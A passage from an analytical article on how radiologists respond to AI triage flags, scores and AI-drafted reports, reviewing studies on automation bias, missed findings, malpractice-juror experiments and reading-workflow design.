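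Each group of three made 30 judgements about these false marks. The residents called the spot clearly normal 19 times without the software and 7 times with it, and their recommendations for a follow-up MRI rose from 9 to 21. The general radiologists' clearly normal calls fell from 18 to 14, which could be chance, and the neuroradiologists' stayed at 19.

The same residents also found every aneurysm with the software, compared with 69% without it. Trusting the software's marks both helped and hurt them. All three groups read faster with the software, by an average of 43 seconds a scan.

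Some features of the study encouraged readers to trust the software. The researchers showed them five correct examples beforehand and told them to look at the software's marks before the original images. The researchers didn't test what happens when the software misses an aneurysm. Many readers weren't very worried about misses, because they assumed the manufacturer had tuned the product to miss very little.

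### When the software misses a cancer

Yan Chen and colleagues at the University of Nottingham tested this with mammograms and published the results in *Radiology* in July 2026. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that ten readers from Britain's breast-screening service read 60 cases without AI, then read them again six weeks later with a commercial product that marked suspicious regions and scored them out of 100. Eye-tracking cameras recorded where they looked. The researchers deliberately chose many cases that the AI got wrong, including 14 cancers that it missed and 14 normal cases that it marked.

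On the cancers that the software missed, the median reader's sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Readers' eye movements changed much less. With AI, they paused on 0.44 spots per second instead of 0.47 (about 6% fewer), for 0.54 seconds each instead of 0.56 (about 4% shorter). Many readers may therefore have looked at the cancer and decided that it was nothing, although the few looks they skipped could have been the important ones.

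False marks had the opposite effect to the one in Munich. Readers recalled fewer healthy women in those cases, and specificity rose from 21% to 39%. The scores may explain this, because a low score can reassure a reader in a way that a yes-or-no triage flag can't. On one normal mammogram, six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area when reading alone, but only two did so after seeing that the software's marks scored 35, 35 and 10.

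The order of the readings could also explain these results. Everyone read without AI first, and if readers had become more reluctant to recall anyone by the second round, sensitivity would have fallen and specificity would have risen, as they did. The 26 cancers that the software marked correctly are the best check, because a general reluctance would have lowered sensitivity for those too.

### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

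A much larger experiment seems to contradict these results. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 radiologists, most of them through companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals. The radiologists read chest X-rays under four conditions, with or without AI predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. The predictions came from a real algorithm, which gave a probability for each disease. The radiologists marked their own probability on a slider and said whether they would treat the patient or follow up. Five experienced chest radiologists set the standard for a correct answer.

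The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Showing radiologists its predictions narrowed the average gap between their assessments and those predictions by 18%, but did not improve their accuracy on average. Access to clinical history, which the AI lacked, reduced their average error by 4%.

Average accuracy stayed flat because gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI was confident that a disease was absent, and less accurate when it gave an intermediate probability. The AI also helped radiologists who were unsure, but it made those who had confidently ruled out a disease less accurate.

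To explain this, the researchers fitted a model of how a radiologist's odds change on seeing the AI result:

$$\log(\text{odds with AI}) = b \times \log(\text{factor from AI}) + d \times \log(\text{odds without AI}).$$

The factor from AI is how many times more likely this AI result is in a patient with the disease than in one without it. An ideal reasoner has $b = d = 1$ and counts only what the AI adds to what the radiologist already knows. The researchers define automation bias as $b > d$, meaning too much relative weight on the AI, and "automation neglect" as $b < d$. In the model that fitted best, the radiologists showed automation neglect. They also treated the AI result as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

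In a made-up example of how these two mistakes combine, a radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI result, taken by itself, multiplies the odds by 6. If it were independent of the radiologist's judgment, the odds would become 6 to 4, a 60% chance. The radiologist gives the AI only half weight ($b = 0.5$), which multiplies the odds by $\sqrt{6} \approx 2.45$ and gives 38%. But the AI result was based on the same faint shadow, so it justifies multiplying the odds by only 1.5, which gives 27%. The radiologist therefore overestimates the chance of disease despite underweighting the AI.

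Radiologists can therefore neglect the AI in the sense Agarwal and colleagues studied, by giving it less weight than its accuracy deserves, and still follow some of its mistakes. Dratsch and colleagues measured how often people went along with a wrong suggestion.

A triage flag gives less information than a probability, but people seem to underweight that sort of advice too. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants received a plain recommendation from an AI and stuck too closely to their first opinion. They gave the AI more weight if they thought it was accurate, and less if they were confident in their own judgement.

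#### Advice from a machine and advice from a person

Researchers disagree about whether people treat AI advice differently from a colleague's. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader checked a first opinion from either AI or a person. The arrangement with AI was less accurate overall (80.8% against 85.0%) because the AI raised more false alarms. But when the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. Sánchez, however, cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they believed it came from AI or a human expert.

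Warnings and training don't reliably protect clinicians from wrong AI advice. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong AI advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of AI training. Those who received language model advice containing deliberate errors reasoned less accurately than those who received advice without the errors. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have helped somewhat.

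### From staged errors to urgent CT scans

None of these experiments used a triage flag on an urgent CT. They contain far more AI errors than radiologists see across all AI results in practice, which is a common objection to them. Sánchez raises it about Dratsch's experiment, in which 30% of the later suggestions were wrong. But the objection doesn't hold for flags, since 79% of the flags for brain bleeds in the veterans' network were false.

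Radiologists who see that many false flags are unlikely to follow them as readily as Dratsch's readers did after ten perfect suggestions, so I expect errors of commission to be much rarer with triage flags than in that experiment. In the Alabama brain-bleed study, radiologists wrongly reported about 5 more bleeds per 1,000 bleed-free scans once they could see the software's results, though the software may not have caused the increase.

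Errors of omission are more worrying, because radiologists seldom see anything that weakens their trust in an unflagged scan. People searching images already miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites research in which accurate computer marks reduced this problem, but inaccurate ones led readers to miss more cancers.

If the full 32-point drop in the eye-tracking study applied to the 10 unflagged bleeds in the example of 1,000 head CTs, radiologists would miss about 3 more bleeds per 1,000 scans. To offset that, the flags would have to prevent about 3 misses among the 90 flagged bleeds. Radiologists who would find 98% of those 90 without the flags would miss fewer than 2, so the flags could not prevent enough misses to make up the difference.

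The real drop might be smaller, since many bleeds are easier to see on CT than an early cancer is on a mammogram. It could also be larger, because the readers in the eye-tracking study had more reason to be suspicious. The AI missed a cancer in almost a quarter of their cases, while the software in the example would miss a bleed in one of every 82 unflagged scans.

A flag with no location is also harder to check than a mark on the scan. The Munich readers could look at the marked spot and decide within seconds whether it was an aneurysm. To reject a flag with no location, a radiologist has to search the whole scan and find nothing. Human-factors researchers suspect that people rely on automation more when its output is hard to verify. If so, commission errors would be more likely with these flags, especially late in a shift.

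Finally, the experimental readings had no consequences for patients. Kim and colleagues think that their readers probably searched more thoroughly than usual because they were told to look for aneurysms, and that people might behave differently under a high workload.

### Time pressure

A radiologist is most likely to need triage software when many scans are waiting, so it matters whether people rely on AI more when they are rushed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 28 pathology experts. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, first without AI and then, after a two-week break, with an AI estimate in view. In each round, they had limited time for half of the images.

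In about 7% of cases, an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer after seeing a wrong AI estimate. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. (Some of the 7% may be people changing their own minds, since two weeks separated the two estimates.)

Researchers often measure such influence as the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{AI estimate} - \text{first estimate}}.$$

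If an expert's first estimate is 40%, the AI's estimate is 60% and the expert settles on 50%, the expert has given the AI's advice a weight of 0.5. People typically move only about 30% of the way towards advice. Using a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate, and that its influence grew under time pressure.

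No comparable experiment with radiologists has turned up. People relied on other kinds of automation more under time pressure in some studies and less in others. The closest evidence from radiology comes from hospital records, which show when each scan took place and who read it.

### Five years of lung-clot flags

Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied 117,063 CT scans for suspected lung clots, taken between 2012 and 2024 at eight sites of one academic health system. The sites introduced the same triage software at different times from August 2019 to July 2022. The software moved flagged scans to the top of the worklist, displayed a bright orange alert and offered a preview image with a heat map over the suspicious area. Unflagged scans kept their place and had a grey marker.

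The researchers had AI results for 53,880 scans and used language-processing software to identify which radiologist reports diagnosed a clot. Nobody independently established whether the AI or the radiologist was right, so the study measures their agreement, not their accuracy.

Radiologists rejected 30% of flags in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate levelled off. They diagnosed a clot on about 2–3% of unflagged scans throughout.

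#### A triage tool that arrived late

For the median radiologist, 99.7% of alerts came after the case was open. This suggests the product hardly worked as triage and mostly gave a second opinion during the reading. Consistent with this, the average time from the doctor's order to the diagnosis was 3.57 hours before the software was introduced and 3.72 hours after. For patients with a clot, it rose from 3.23 to 3.61 hours.

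The researchers measured time from when the scan was ordered, so their totals include the waits for the scanner and in the worklist. Reading time can't be determined from these totals, so they can't confirm the researchers' suggestion that radiologists spent longer reviewing flagged scans.

The 99.7% figure also may not describe flagged scans well. It covers 148 radiologists who received an average of 702 notifications each, or about 104,000 in total. The software flagged only about 5,700 of the scans, so most of the notifications must have been something other than the first alert about a flagged scan.

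The paper also reports no change in mortality and presents this as a sign that faster work did patients no harm, but deaths within 30 days rose from 4.34% to 5.13% of patients, an increase of more than five times the standard error. The pandemic began a few months after the largest sites switched the software on and could easily account for the increase, so the mortality figures don't show whether the software harmed patients.

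#### Differences between radiologists

Even after five years, some radiologists rejected about half of their flags while others accepted nearly all of them. The 95th-percentile rejection rate fell from about 65% to 30% by year two, then rose to 50%.

Chance probably explains part of this spread, because many of these radiologists saw very few flags. The least active quarter read only 300 of the scans with AI results. At the usual flag rate, that is about 32 flags among 44 people. The next quarter saw about four flags each. If every radiologist saw four flags and rejected 15% of flags on average, 11% would reject at least half by chance, so two rejected flags are too little evidence for a hospital to label someone a sceptic.

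Radiologists could hover the cursor over the AI's key image to inspect it. Those who did this for about 26% of alerts accepted 91% of flags, while those who did it rarely (8%) or often (45%) accepted 81%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the radiologists who rarely hovered ignored the software, while those who hovered often checked it closely enough to catch its errors. This is plausible, but each group had fewer than 40 people and the pattern was one of many the researchers looked for.

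In the laboratory, experience protected readers against wrong advice, but in this study, years since medical school had no clear relation to how often radiologists accepted flags. However, the comparison included only the senior radiologists who sign reports, and in Munich the software influenced residents most.

The records show little evidence that workload affected how often radiologists rejected flags. They rejected 18.5% of flags by day, 16.3% in the evening and 15.4% at night, a difference that could be due to chance. Rejection rates were almost the same on weekends and weekdays, and almost the same for radiologists who read few scans and those who read many. But the study did not measure how many scans were waiting when a radiologist accepted or rejected a flag. A night shift can be quiet, and a radiologist who reads many scans over a year isn't necessarily rushed.

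### Why agreement is higher on unflagged scans

In the paper's main results, radiologists agreed with 84% of the software's flags and 97% of its findings of no clot. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that radiologists accept negative results more readily, but the same gap would appear if the radiologists had ignored the software completely.

In a hypothetical example, two readers never see each other's results, and their errors are unrelated. Clots are present in 10% of scans, and each reader has 92% sensitivity and 99% specificity.

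| Per 1,000 scans | Observed | Two separate readers |
|---|---|---|
| Both find a clot | 89 | 85 |
| Only the software does | 17 | 16 |
| Only the radiologist does | 16 | 16 |
| Neither does | 878 | 883 |
| Agreement when the software finds a clot | 83.7% | 83.9% |
| Agreement when it finds none | 98.2% | 98.2% |

(The paper's 84% and 97% are averages in which every radiologist counts equally. The percentages here count every scan equally.)

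Per 1,000 scans, there are 17 disagreements among the roughly 106 flagged scans and 16 among the almost 900 unflagged ones, a much higher rate for flagged scans. This is expected when a finding is rare, because any two competent readers will agree more often on its absence than on its presence.

The same calculation can be done in reverse, starting from the radiologists' reports. The software had flagged 85% of the scans in which radiologists reported a clot and left unflagged 98% of those in which they reported none. The reports can't have caused this difference, because the software had no access to them.

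Radiologists may still have relied heavily on the absence of a flag, as the eye-tracking study would suggest, but agreement rates can't show whether they did. If the software misses a clot and the radiologist then misses it too, the scan counts among the 878 on which both agree, even though this is the kind of error a hospital most needs to find.

### Why radiologists stopped rejecting flags

Rejections fell from 30% to 12% while clots stayed about equally rare, so the rarity of clots can't explain the drop. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues offer three explanations, each of which should leave different evidence. Radiologists may have learned that the software was often right, started to defer to it, or worried about liability if they rejected a flag that turned out to be true.

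| | Flags that radiologists newly accept | Reading of unflagged scans | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Mostly true ones | As careful as before | Faster change among radiologists who see many flags and hear what happened to the patients |
| Deference | True and false ones alike | Less careful, with more missed clots | Shorter checks of flagged scans |
| Liability pressure | True and false ones, especially doubtful cases | As careful as before | Hedged wording, extra tests, and reports that differ from private opinion |

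Two of the Munich readers told Kim and colleagues that they would feel compelled to follow up a marked spot for legal reasons, even if they doubted that it was an aneurysm. Another said that a positive AI result unsettles referring doctors, who expect the radiologist to justify disagreeing with it. Sánchez notes that a doctor may be liable for following a wrong recommendation as well as for rejecting a correct one. For a lung clot, though, rejecting a correct flag probably feels riskier than following a wrong one, because a death after a rejected flag leaves an obvious record.

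Radiologists' average rate of clot diagnoses on unflagged scans held steady, which is weak evidence that they were not deferring to the software. If they had begun to rely on the software to find clots, they should have found fewer of the ones it missed. The evidence is weak because some of these diagnoses were probably false positives, and because the median radiologist's rate fell.

None of the three explanations easily accounts for how little the rate of clot diagnoses changed. The software flagged 10.7% of scans, so accepting an additional 18% of those flags should have produced about 1.9 more clot diagnoses per 100 scans. Yet radiologists diagnosed clots in 10.11% of scans before the software and 10.25% after, with a standard error of 0.18 points on the difference. Doctors may have been ordering scans for patients at lower risk of clots, which would have hidden the increase. The share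 of scans from emergency departments did rise from 56% to 75%.

Alternatively, radiologists may have rejected fewer flags because later versions of the software raised fewer false ones, without any change in their own behaviour. The researchers say the core functions stayed the same while the interface improved, but they don't report the software's accuracy year by year. Several sites also joined after the first year, and their radiologists may have been more willing to accept flags from the start.

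Repeat scans weakly suggest that some of the rejected flags were correct. When a patient had another scan within 30 days of a rejected flag, the radiologist and the software both found a clot on the new scan in 31% of cases, or about 8 of 26 patients, judging from the percentages. But patients who return for another scan are likely to be sicker than the rest, and a new clot can form within a month.

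Experts could test these explanations by rereading flagged scans from the first and third years without seeing the software's results. A hospital can run the same kind of check on its own flags after launch. If the newly accepted flags were mostly true, learning would be the best explanation. If many were false, deference and liability pressure would both remain possible. Asking radiologists in confidence how likely they had thought a clot was would help to separate those two, because a radiologist who defers to the software believes the flag, while one who fears a lawsuit may not.

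## Designing the reading and the sign-off

A hospital that installs triage software has to decide when radiologists see the AI result, how much of it they see, what they record when they disagree with it, and when a colleague should read the scan too. Otherwise, it gets the vendor's default settings.

### Before, during or after a first judgement

Radiologists usually see the flag before or while they read the scan. The software can instead hide the flag until they commit to a first judgement, for example by clicking "bleed" or "no bleed", then show it and let them look again. According to *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*, people's errors often come from perception, fatigue or distraction, and AI errors from unfamiliar cases or missing context, so the two overlap only partly. Two opinions formed separately can therefore correct each other, but much of that benefit is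 lost if the radiologist knows the AI result from the start.

Reordering the worklist makes it hard to keep the first judgement independent, even if the hospital hides the flag. Suppose a radiologist opens a head CT taken six minutes ago, with no STAT order, while other patients have been waiting for 40 minutes. The software must have flagged it. In the example of 1,000 head CTs, a flag raises the chance of a bleed from 10% to 50%. A scan that has already waited an hour probably has no flag, which lowers the chance to about 1.2%. The radiologist can make either inference before looking at the images. Removing arrival times from the worklist would help only a little, because the scan time usually appears on the images.

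A department could make a scan's place in the queue a weaker clue to the AI's result by also moving up some unflagged scans at random. If it moved up one unflagged scan for every flagged one, a scan at the front of the queue would have a 26% chance of showing a bleed instead of 50%. With one radiologist who is busy 80% of the time, flagged patients would wait 11 minutes instead of 9, but patients left at the back would wait 56 minutes instead of 47. Nobody seems to have tested this, and the longer wait would be hard to justify to the patients at the back.

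It is more realistic to let the queue position reveal something but withhold the details, such as the suspected finding and any heat map, until the radiologist has made a first judgement. If several AI products share a worklist, a scan near the front could then be urgent for any of several reasons, so the radiologist still has to search all of it.

There is little direct evidence that this order improves accuracy. In *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation*, radiologists made diagnoses from written brain MRI findings, first on their own and then with suggestions from the language model DeepSeek-R1. They changed 25.6% of their diagnoses, and 81% of the changes were correct. Accuracy rose from 77% to 93%, but about 6% of the initially correct diagnoses became wrong. Making a judgement first therefore doesn't fully protect a reader from bad advice. The study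 had no group that saw the AI's answer first, so it can't show whether the order matters.

Committing to a reading before seeing the AI result may cause a different error. People tend to stick too closely to their first opinion when advice arrives later, so a radiologist who has just clicked "no bleed" may be too quick to dismiss a correct flag.

How much time a second look adds depends on what it involves. A three-second click on every scan adds 50 minutes per 1,000 scans. With one radiologist, that lengthens the average wait by about 1 minute at a traffic intensity of 0.8 and by 22 minutes at 0.95. A second full read of each of the 180 flagged scans, at 10 minutes a read, would add 1,800 minutes. That would raise traffic intensity from 0.8 to 0.94 and the average wait from 40 minutes to more than three hours.

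### How mock jurors judged one reading and two

There is better evidence that reading the scan first without AI protects the radiologist legally. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, Michael Bernstein, a psychologist at Brown University, and colleagues gave 282 people a hypothetical malpractice case. A 50-year-old arrives at the emergency department with acute neurological symptoms and has a head CT. The AI correctly flags the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist sees no bleeding. The patient then receives t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that makes bleeding worse, and suffers irreversible brain damage.

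Half of the participants read that the radiologist had interpreted the scan once, after seeing the AI result. The others read that the radiologist had interpreted it twice, first without the AI and then with it. In the single-read group, 106 of 142 (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) in the double-read group (P = 0.0002). (Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes jurors as "almost 50% more likely" to side with the patient after a single read. The percentages work out to 41% more likely.)

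In an earlier experiment by the same group with a similar case, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the story involved no AI, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). Reading twice therefore seems to remove roughly all of the penalty for contradicting a correct flag.

The double-read radiologist, unlike the single-read one, formed an opinion before seeing the AI result and looked at the scan twice. The experiment can't separate the effects of these differences, so a quick click to record an opinion before the flag appears may not impress a jury as much as a full second reading. The participants also answered after reading a short story, without hearing witnesses or deliberating. The radiologist in the story rejected the AI's flag, so the experiment doesn't show how jurors would judge a double read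 if the software had missed the bleed too.

In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein says each practice has to weigh the longer reading time against the legal protection. In a busy department, longer readings would make other patients wait longer.

### What the flag shows

A flag can mark the suspicious spot, give a score, or show nothing beyond a new place in the queue. (US clearance for triage alone doesn't cover marks on the diagnostic images.)

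A mark lets the radiologist check a suspected finding in seconds. But it also draws attention to one place, and people who concentrate on one thing can miss another in plain sight. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched chest CTs for lung nodules. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and 83% of the radiologists missed it. The article suggests that AI could reduce such misses by highlighting every abnormality. Brain-bleed software highlights only suspected bleeds, though, so its marks could draw attention away from a skull fracture.

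A score shows the reader how suspicious the software rates a finding. After an experiment in which wrong AI advice led pathologists into errors, *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* recommended adding confidence measures, but noted that their effect on trainees still needs a long-term study. In experiments, low scores may have helped mammogram readers dismiss false marks, but intermediate probabilities made the radiologists in Agarwal's study less accurate.

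Scores can also mislead because "90" looks like a 90% chance of disease. Suppose that in the manufacturer's test group, where half the patients had a bleed, 90% of scans with that score did show one. If the software works equally well elsewhere, the chance for a local patient follows from

$$\text{local odds} = \text{odds from the score} \times \frac{\text{odds of disease locally}}{\text{odds of disease in the test group}}.$$

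A score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1 in a test group where half the scans showed a bleed. Where only 10% of scans show a bleed, the same score means odds of $9 \times \tfrac{1}{9} = 1$, which is a 50% chance. At 2% prevalence, the odds are $9 \times \tfrac{1}{49}$, which is a chance of about 16%. A hospital that wants to display scores should therefore convert them using its own records, or show how many recent local flags with a similar score were correct.

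Showing radiologists only a scan's new queue position avoids narrowing their attention or giving them a score to misread. But they take longer to dismiss false flags, especially in a department with three products, where they may not know which disease the software suspects.

No study has compared all three displays on urgent CTs. A sensible compromise is to name the suspected finding when the radiologist opens the scan and keep the heat map one click away, for use after a first look. The radiologist then knows what to look for, but still searches the scan before seeing where the software flagged it.

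### Recording an override

When radiologists reject a flag, a short record of the reason helps the hospital find out whether they or the software were right. But having to record a reason can also make them reluctant to reject flags. Grayson Baird, who worked on the mock-juror study, told Penn State, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." Baird added that patients suffer as a result, through anxiety and unnecessary follow-up tests.

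The form can also give a tired radiologist a small reason to accept a flag, if accepting takes no effort and rejecting requires a typed explanation. It is better to ask for one click either way, with a short list of reasons for rejection such as calcification, an old stroke or an image artifact. At five seconds each, responding to the 180 flags per 1,000 scans takes 15 minutes. Typing a 30-second explanation for each of the 90 false flags would take 45 minutes.

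The system can fill in the rest automatically, including the software version, the AI result and the time it appeared. The time matters because a radiologist shouldn't be blamed for ignoring a flag that arrived after the report was complete. The system should also compare signed reports with the AI results for unflagged scans. Otherwise the log will contain only the software's false alarms, and not the bleeds it missed but radiologists found.

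Jurors may judge an override differently if they know how often the software is wrong. Bernstein's earlier experiment randomly assigned 1,334 US adults to different versions of two cases, a missed brain bleed and a missed lung cancer. In some versions, participants learned the AI's false discovery rate, which is the share of its flags that are false, or 1 minus the positive predictive value. These are the shares who held the radiologist liable, as reported by AZmed, a maker of radiology AI, and in AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

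| | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| AI flagged it, radiologist missed it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| Same, with the false discovery rate disclosed | 48.8% | 73.1% |
| AI and radiologist both missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |

The false discovery rate disclosed in the brain-bleed case was 50%, the same as in the example of 1,000 head CTs. If half of all flags are false, rejecting one does not suggest carelessness, and participants seem to have understood that. The effect in the cancer case was much smaller, so disclosure may not always help. A hospital can use this defence only if it knows its own false discovery rate at the time of the error, which is a reason to keep override records.

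Such records lose their value if radiologists click the first reason on the list every time. If one reason suddenly becomes more common, or a radiologist has used the same one for months, the department should talk to the radiologists involved before drawing conclusions about the software.

### Calling a second reader

In the example, calling a second radiologist whenever the first disagrees with the software would mean second readings for about 100 scans per 1,000, nearly all of them false flags. If each second reading takes 10 minutes and the department adds no staff, traffic intensity rises from 0.8 to 0.88 and the average wait rises from 40 minutes to about 81. A department already at 0.95 would receive more work than it could finish.

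The second reader would find few errors for all that work. If the first radiologist correctly rejects all 90 false flags but also rejects 2 of the 90 true ones, the second reader has to read 92 scans to find 2 missed bleeds. If the first radiologist also misses 3 of the 10 bleeds that the software didn't flag, the second reader would see none of those scans, because the radiologist's reading matches the software's result.

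A narrower rule would reserve the second reader for cases in which a missed bleed would be especially dangerous, such as the mock-juror case, where the patient was about to receive a clot-dissolving drug. If 5 of the 92 rejected flags came before such a treatment, the extra reading would take 50 minutes per 1,000 scans. But stroke treatment is urgent, so the hospital needs someone who can look within a minute or two. Ideally, the second reader forms an opinion before hearing the first reader's, because hearing "I think this flag is false" may sway them to agree.

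Software can also check finished reports. Shen et al. (2026) used DeepSeek-R1 to proofread emergency radiology reports. In real-world use, it found 117 true errors, and 56.5% of its alerts were correct, which implies about 90 false ones. Another proofreading system, described by Yi and colleagues, raised its positive predictive value from 6.3% to 15.9% by checking its own alerts, so most were still false. *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors* describes a more negative result from testing two language models on reports with planted errors, though both models are now old. Software that checks only the text can catch a report that mentions the left side in one sentence and the right side in the next, but it can't catch a bleed that the report never mentions.

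#### Scheduling the radiologists who check the AI

*When AI Is Not Enough*, an operations-research paper, treats the radiologist's whole job as a check on the AI. In its model, software sorts scans into suspected positives and suspected negatives, which wait in separate queues until one of several radiologists confirms or corrects the software's result. The paper examines which queue an available radiologist should turn to next.

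The paper adapts a scheduling rule that ranks queues by $c\mu/\theta$, where $c$ is the penalty for each minute a patient waits, $\mu$ is the number of scans a radiologist can read per minute, and $\theta$ is the rate at which patients leave the queue before their scans are read. The adapted rule accounts for the software's sensitivity and specificity and for the different penalties for false positives and false negatives. It also includes an "anchoring effect", in which radiologists spend longer on scans that the AI has misclassified.

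In the brain-bleed example, ignoring $\theta$, suppose the harm from each minute of delay depends only on the chance of a bleed. That harm is then 0.5 for a flagged scan and 0.012 for an unflagged one, a ratio of about 41. If misclassified scans take 1.2 minutes longer to read, flagged scans average 10.6 minutes and unflagged ones about 10. Dividing harm by reading time lowers the ratio to about 39, so flagged scans should still go first by a wide margin. Anchoring could reverse the order only between groups with similar harm-to-time ratios, such as flags from two products with almost the same positive predictive value.

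The paper also extends the model with limits on waiting times, so that suspected negatives don't wait indefinitely. The proposed policy beat a widely used benchmark in numerical tests, but those tests don't show how real radiologists would behave. Anchoring adds time in this model, whereas the Munich radiologists read faster with AI marks.

### Reports that start as an AI draft

Some systems go beyond flagging and write a draft report for the radiologist to edit. The draft presents the AI's opinion as finished prose, which takes less work to accept than to change.

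The study from Changi General Hospital in Singapore combined such a tool with triage. Sridharan and colleagues had eight radiologists with 9 to 24 years of experience report 1,054 chest X-rays twice. They first worked through the live worklist in order of arrival, without AI. Four weeks later, they reported the same images from an AI-sorted worklist. The software listed each suspected finding with a probability and a heat map, and put the findings the radiologist accepted into a structured report.

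The median time from opening an image to finalising its report fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds. For images the software classed as normal, it fell from 2 minutes to 12 seconds. For the 28 most critical images, it fell from 3 minutes to just under 2 minutes.

#### Two tools switched on together

The study tested both tools together, so it can't show how much time each saved. The faster reporting probably came mostly from the drafts and the AI findings displayed with them, since reordering affects only the wait before reading. The readers had also seen every image before, and a different computer system recorded the times in the second session.

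Neither reordering the images nor reporting them faster can account for the fall in average turnaround time from 876 to 82 minutes. Reordering alone should have delayed the normal images, but their turnaround time fell almost as much as that of the critical ones. Each radiologist had about 130 images, so even if they read them all in one sitting, saving two minutes on each would shorten the average wait by only about two hours, not thirteen.

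The most likely explanation is that the two sessions were not comparable. The median turnaround time in the first session was more than 11 hours, longer than most shifts, so it probably included time when nobody was reading. A fairer test would compare four groups: neither tool, reordering alone, drafting alone, and both. The researchers recommend a similar design.

#### Removing a finding is not the same as being right

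Radiologists removed at least one AI finding in 46.7% of cases and added one that the AI had missed in 3.1%. Sridharan and colleagues take this as indirect evidence that the radiologists stayed vigilant. It does show that they didn't accept everything, but the researchers say they didn't assess accuracy, so we don't know whether the removed findings were false or the remaining ones true. EMJ's *AI Tools Can Improve Accuracy in Radiograph Reporting* describes another study in which radiologists may have overridden correct suggestions because they knew the AI was experimental.

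The removals also provide little evidence about omissions, because the radiologist has nothing to remove from an image that the software labels normal. These were the images that took 12 seconds.

Radiologists and software agreed about pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on 99.1% of images. Even this high agreement on a dangerous finding is less reassuring than it looks, because there were 10 disagreements in a study with only 28 critical images. The same radiologists had already reported every image without AI, so a good first step in measuring accuracy would be to compare each image's two reports and ask an expert to settle the differences.

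#### Drafts in everyday use at Northwestern

*Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) compared 11,980 X-ray reports that began as AI drafts at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago with 11,980 earlier reports by the same radiologists. The average reporting time fell from 189 to 160 seconds, or 15.5%, but didn't change for colleagues who didn't use the drafts. Other radiologists rated 800 of the reports, half from each group, without knowing which had involved AI, and found no difference in clinical accuracy. Radiologists later issued corrections to 17 of the AI-assisted reports and 16 of the others.

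This evidence is much stronger than the Singapore study's, and the saving is much smaller. But the radiologists chose when to use a draft, so they may have avoided drafts for difficult images. The corrections also include only errors that someone noticed.

*A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025) suggests how many errors might go unnoticed. When radiologists reviewed chest X-ray reports, they found a critical error in 3.0% of those written by radiologists and 4.6% of unedited AI drafts. If Northwestern's earlier reports had the same 3% error rate, about 360 would have contained a critical error, and the 16 corrections would have fixed fewer than one in twenty of them. The peer review would have included about 12 such reports in each group of 400. A simple comparison of groups that size would detect a doubling of the error rate only about half the time. The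 Northwestern result is therefore good evidence against a large loss of accuracy, but a moderate loss could have gone undetected.

At the same error rates, 46 of every 1,000 drafts would contain a critical error, compared with 30 of every 1,000 reports written from scratch. To match their usual standard, radiologists would have to fix at least 16 of those 46 drafts while editing, without introducing new errors. *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024) tested this kind of editing by planting one to three errors in half of its simulated drafts. The study had only three readers, but a hospital could run the same exercise with its own staff and old cases before it starts using drafts.

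Drafts can also improve accuracy. In AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model validated in chest x-ray study*, five radiologists read 758 chest X-rays 14 seconds faster on average with drafts, and detected certain findings more often. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, junior radiologists who edited AI drafts wrote reports that scored 4.36 for quality, compared with 4.12 for juniors working alone. A senior radiologist reviewed and finalised every report, which is sensible while a department is still learning what its drafts get wrong.

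A draft can also serve as a triage flag. Huang and colleagues used the text of the drafts to look for unexpected collapsed lungs in 97,651 X-rays, without showing anyone the alerts. The system raised only 78 flags, of which 56 (72%) were true, and caught 24 of the 33 cases it was meant to find. Flags were ready in a median of 24 seconds, while radiologists had notified the treating team after a median of 24.5 minutes. If a hospital used the drafts for both reporting and triage, one misreading by the software could leave a patient at the back of the queue and then give the radiologist a draft that called the lungs normal.

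### What EU law requires, and from when

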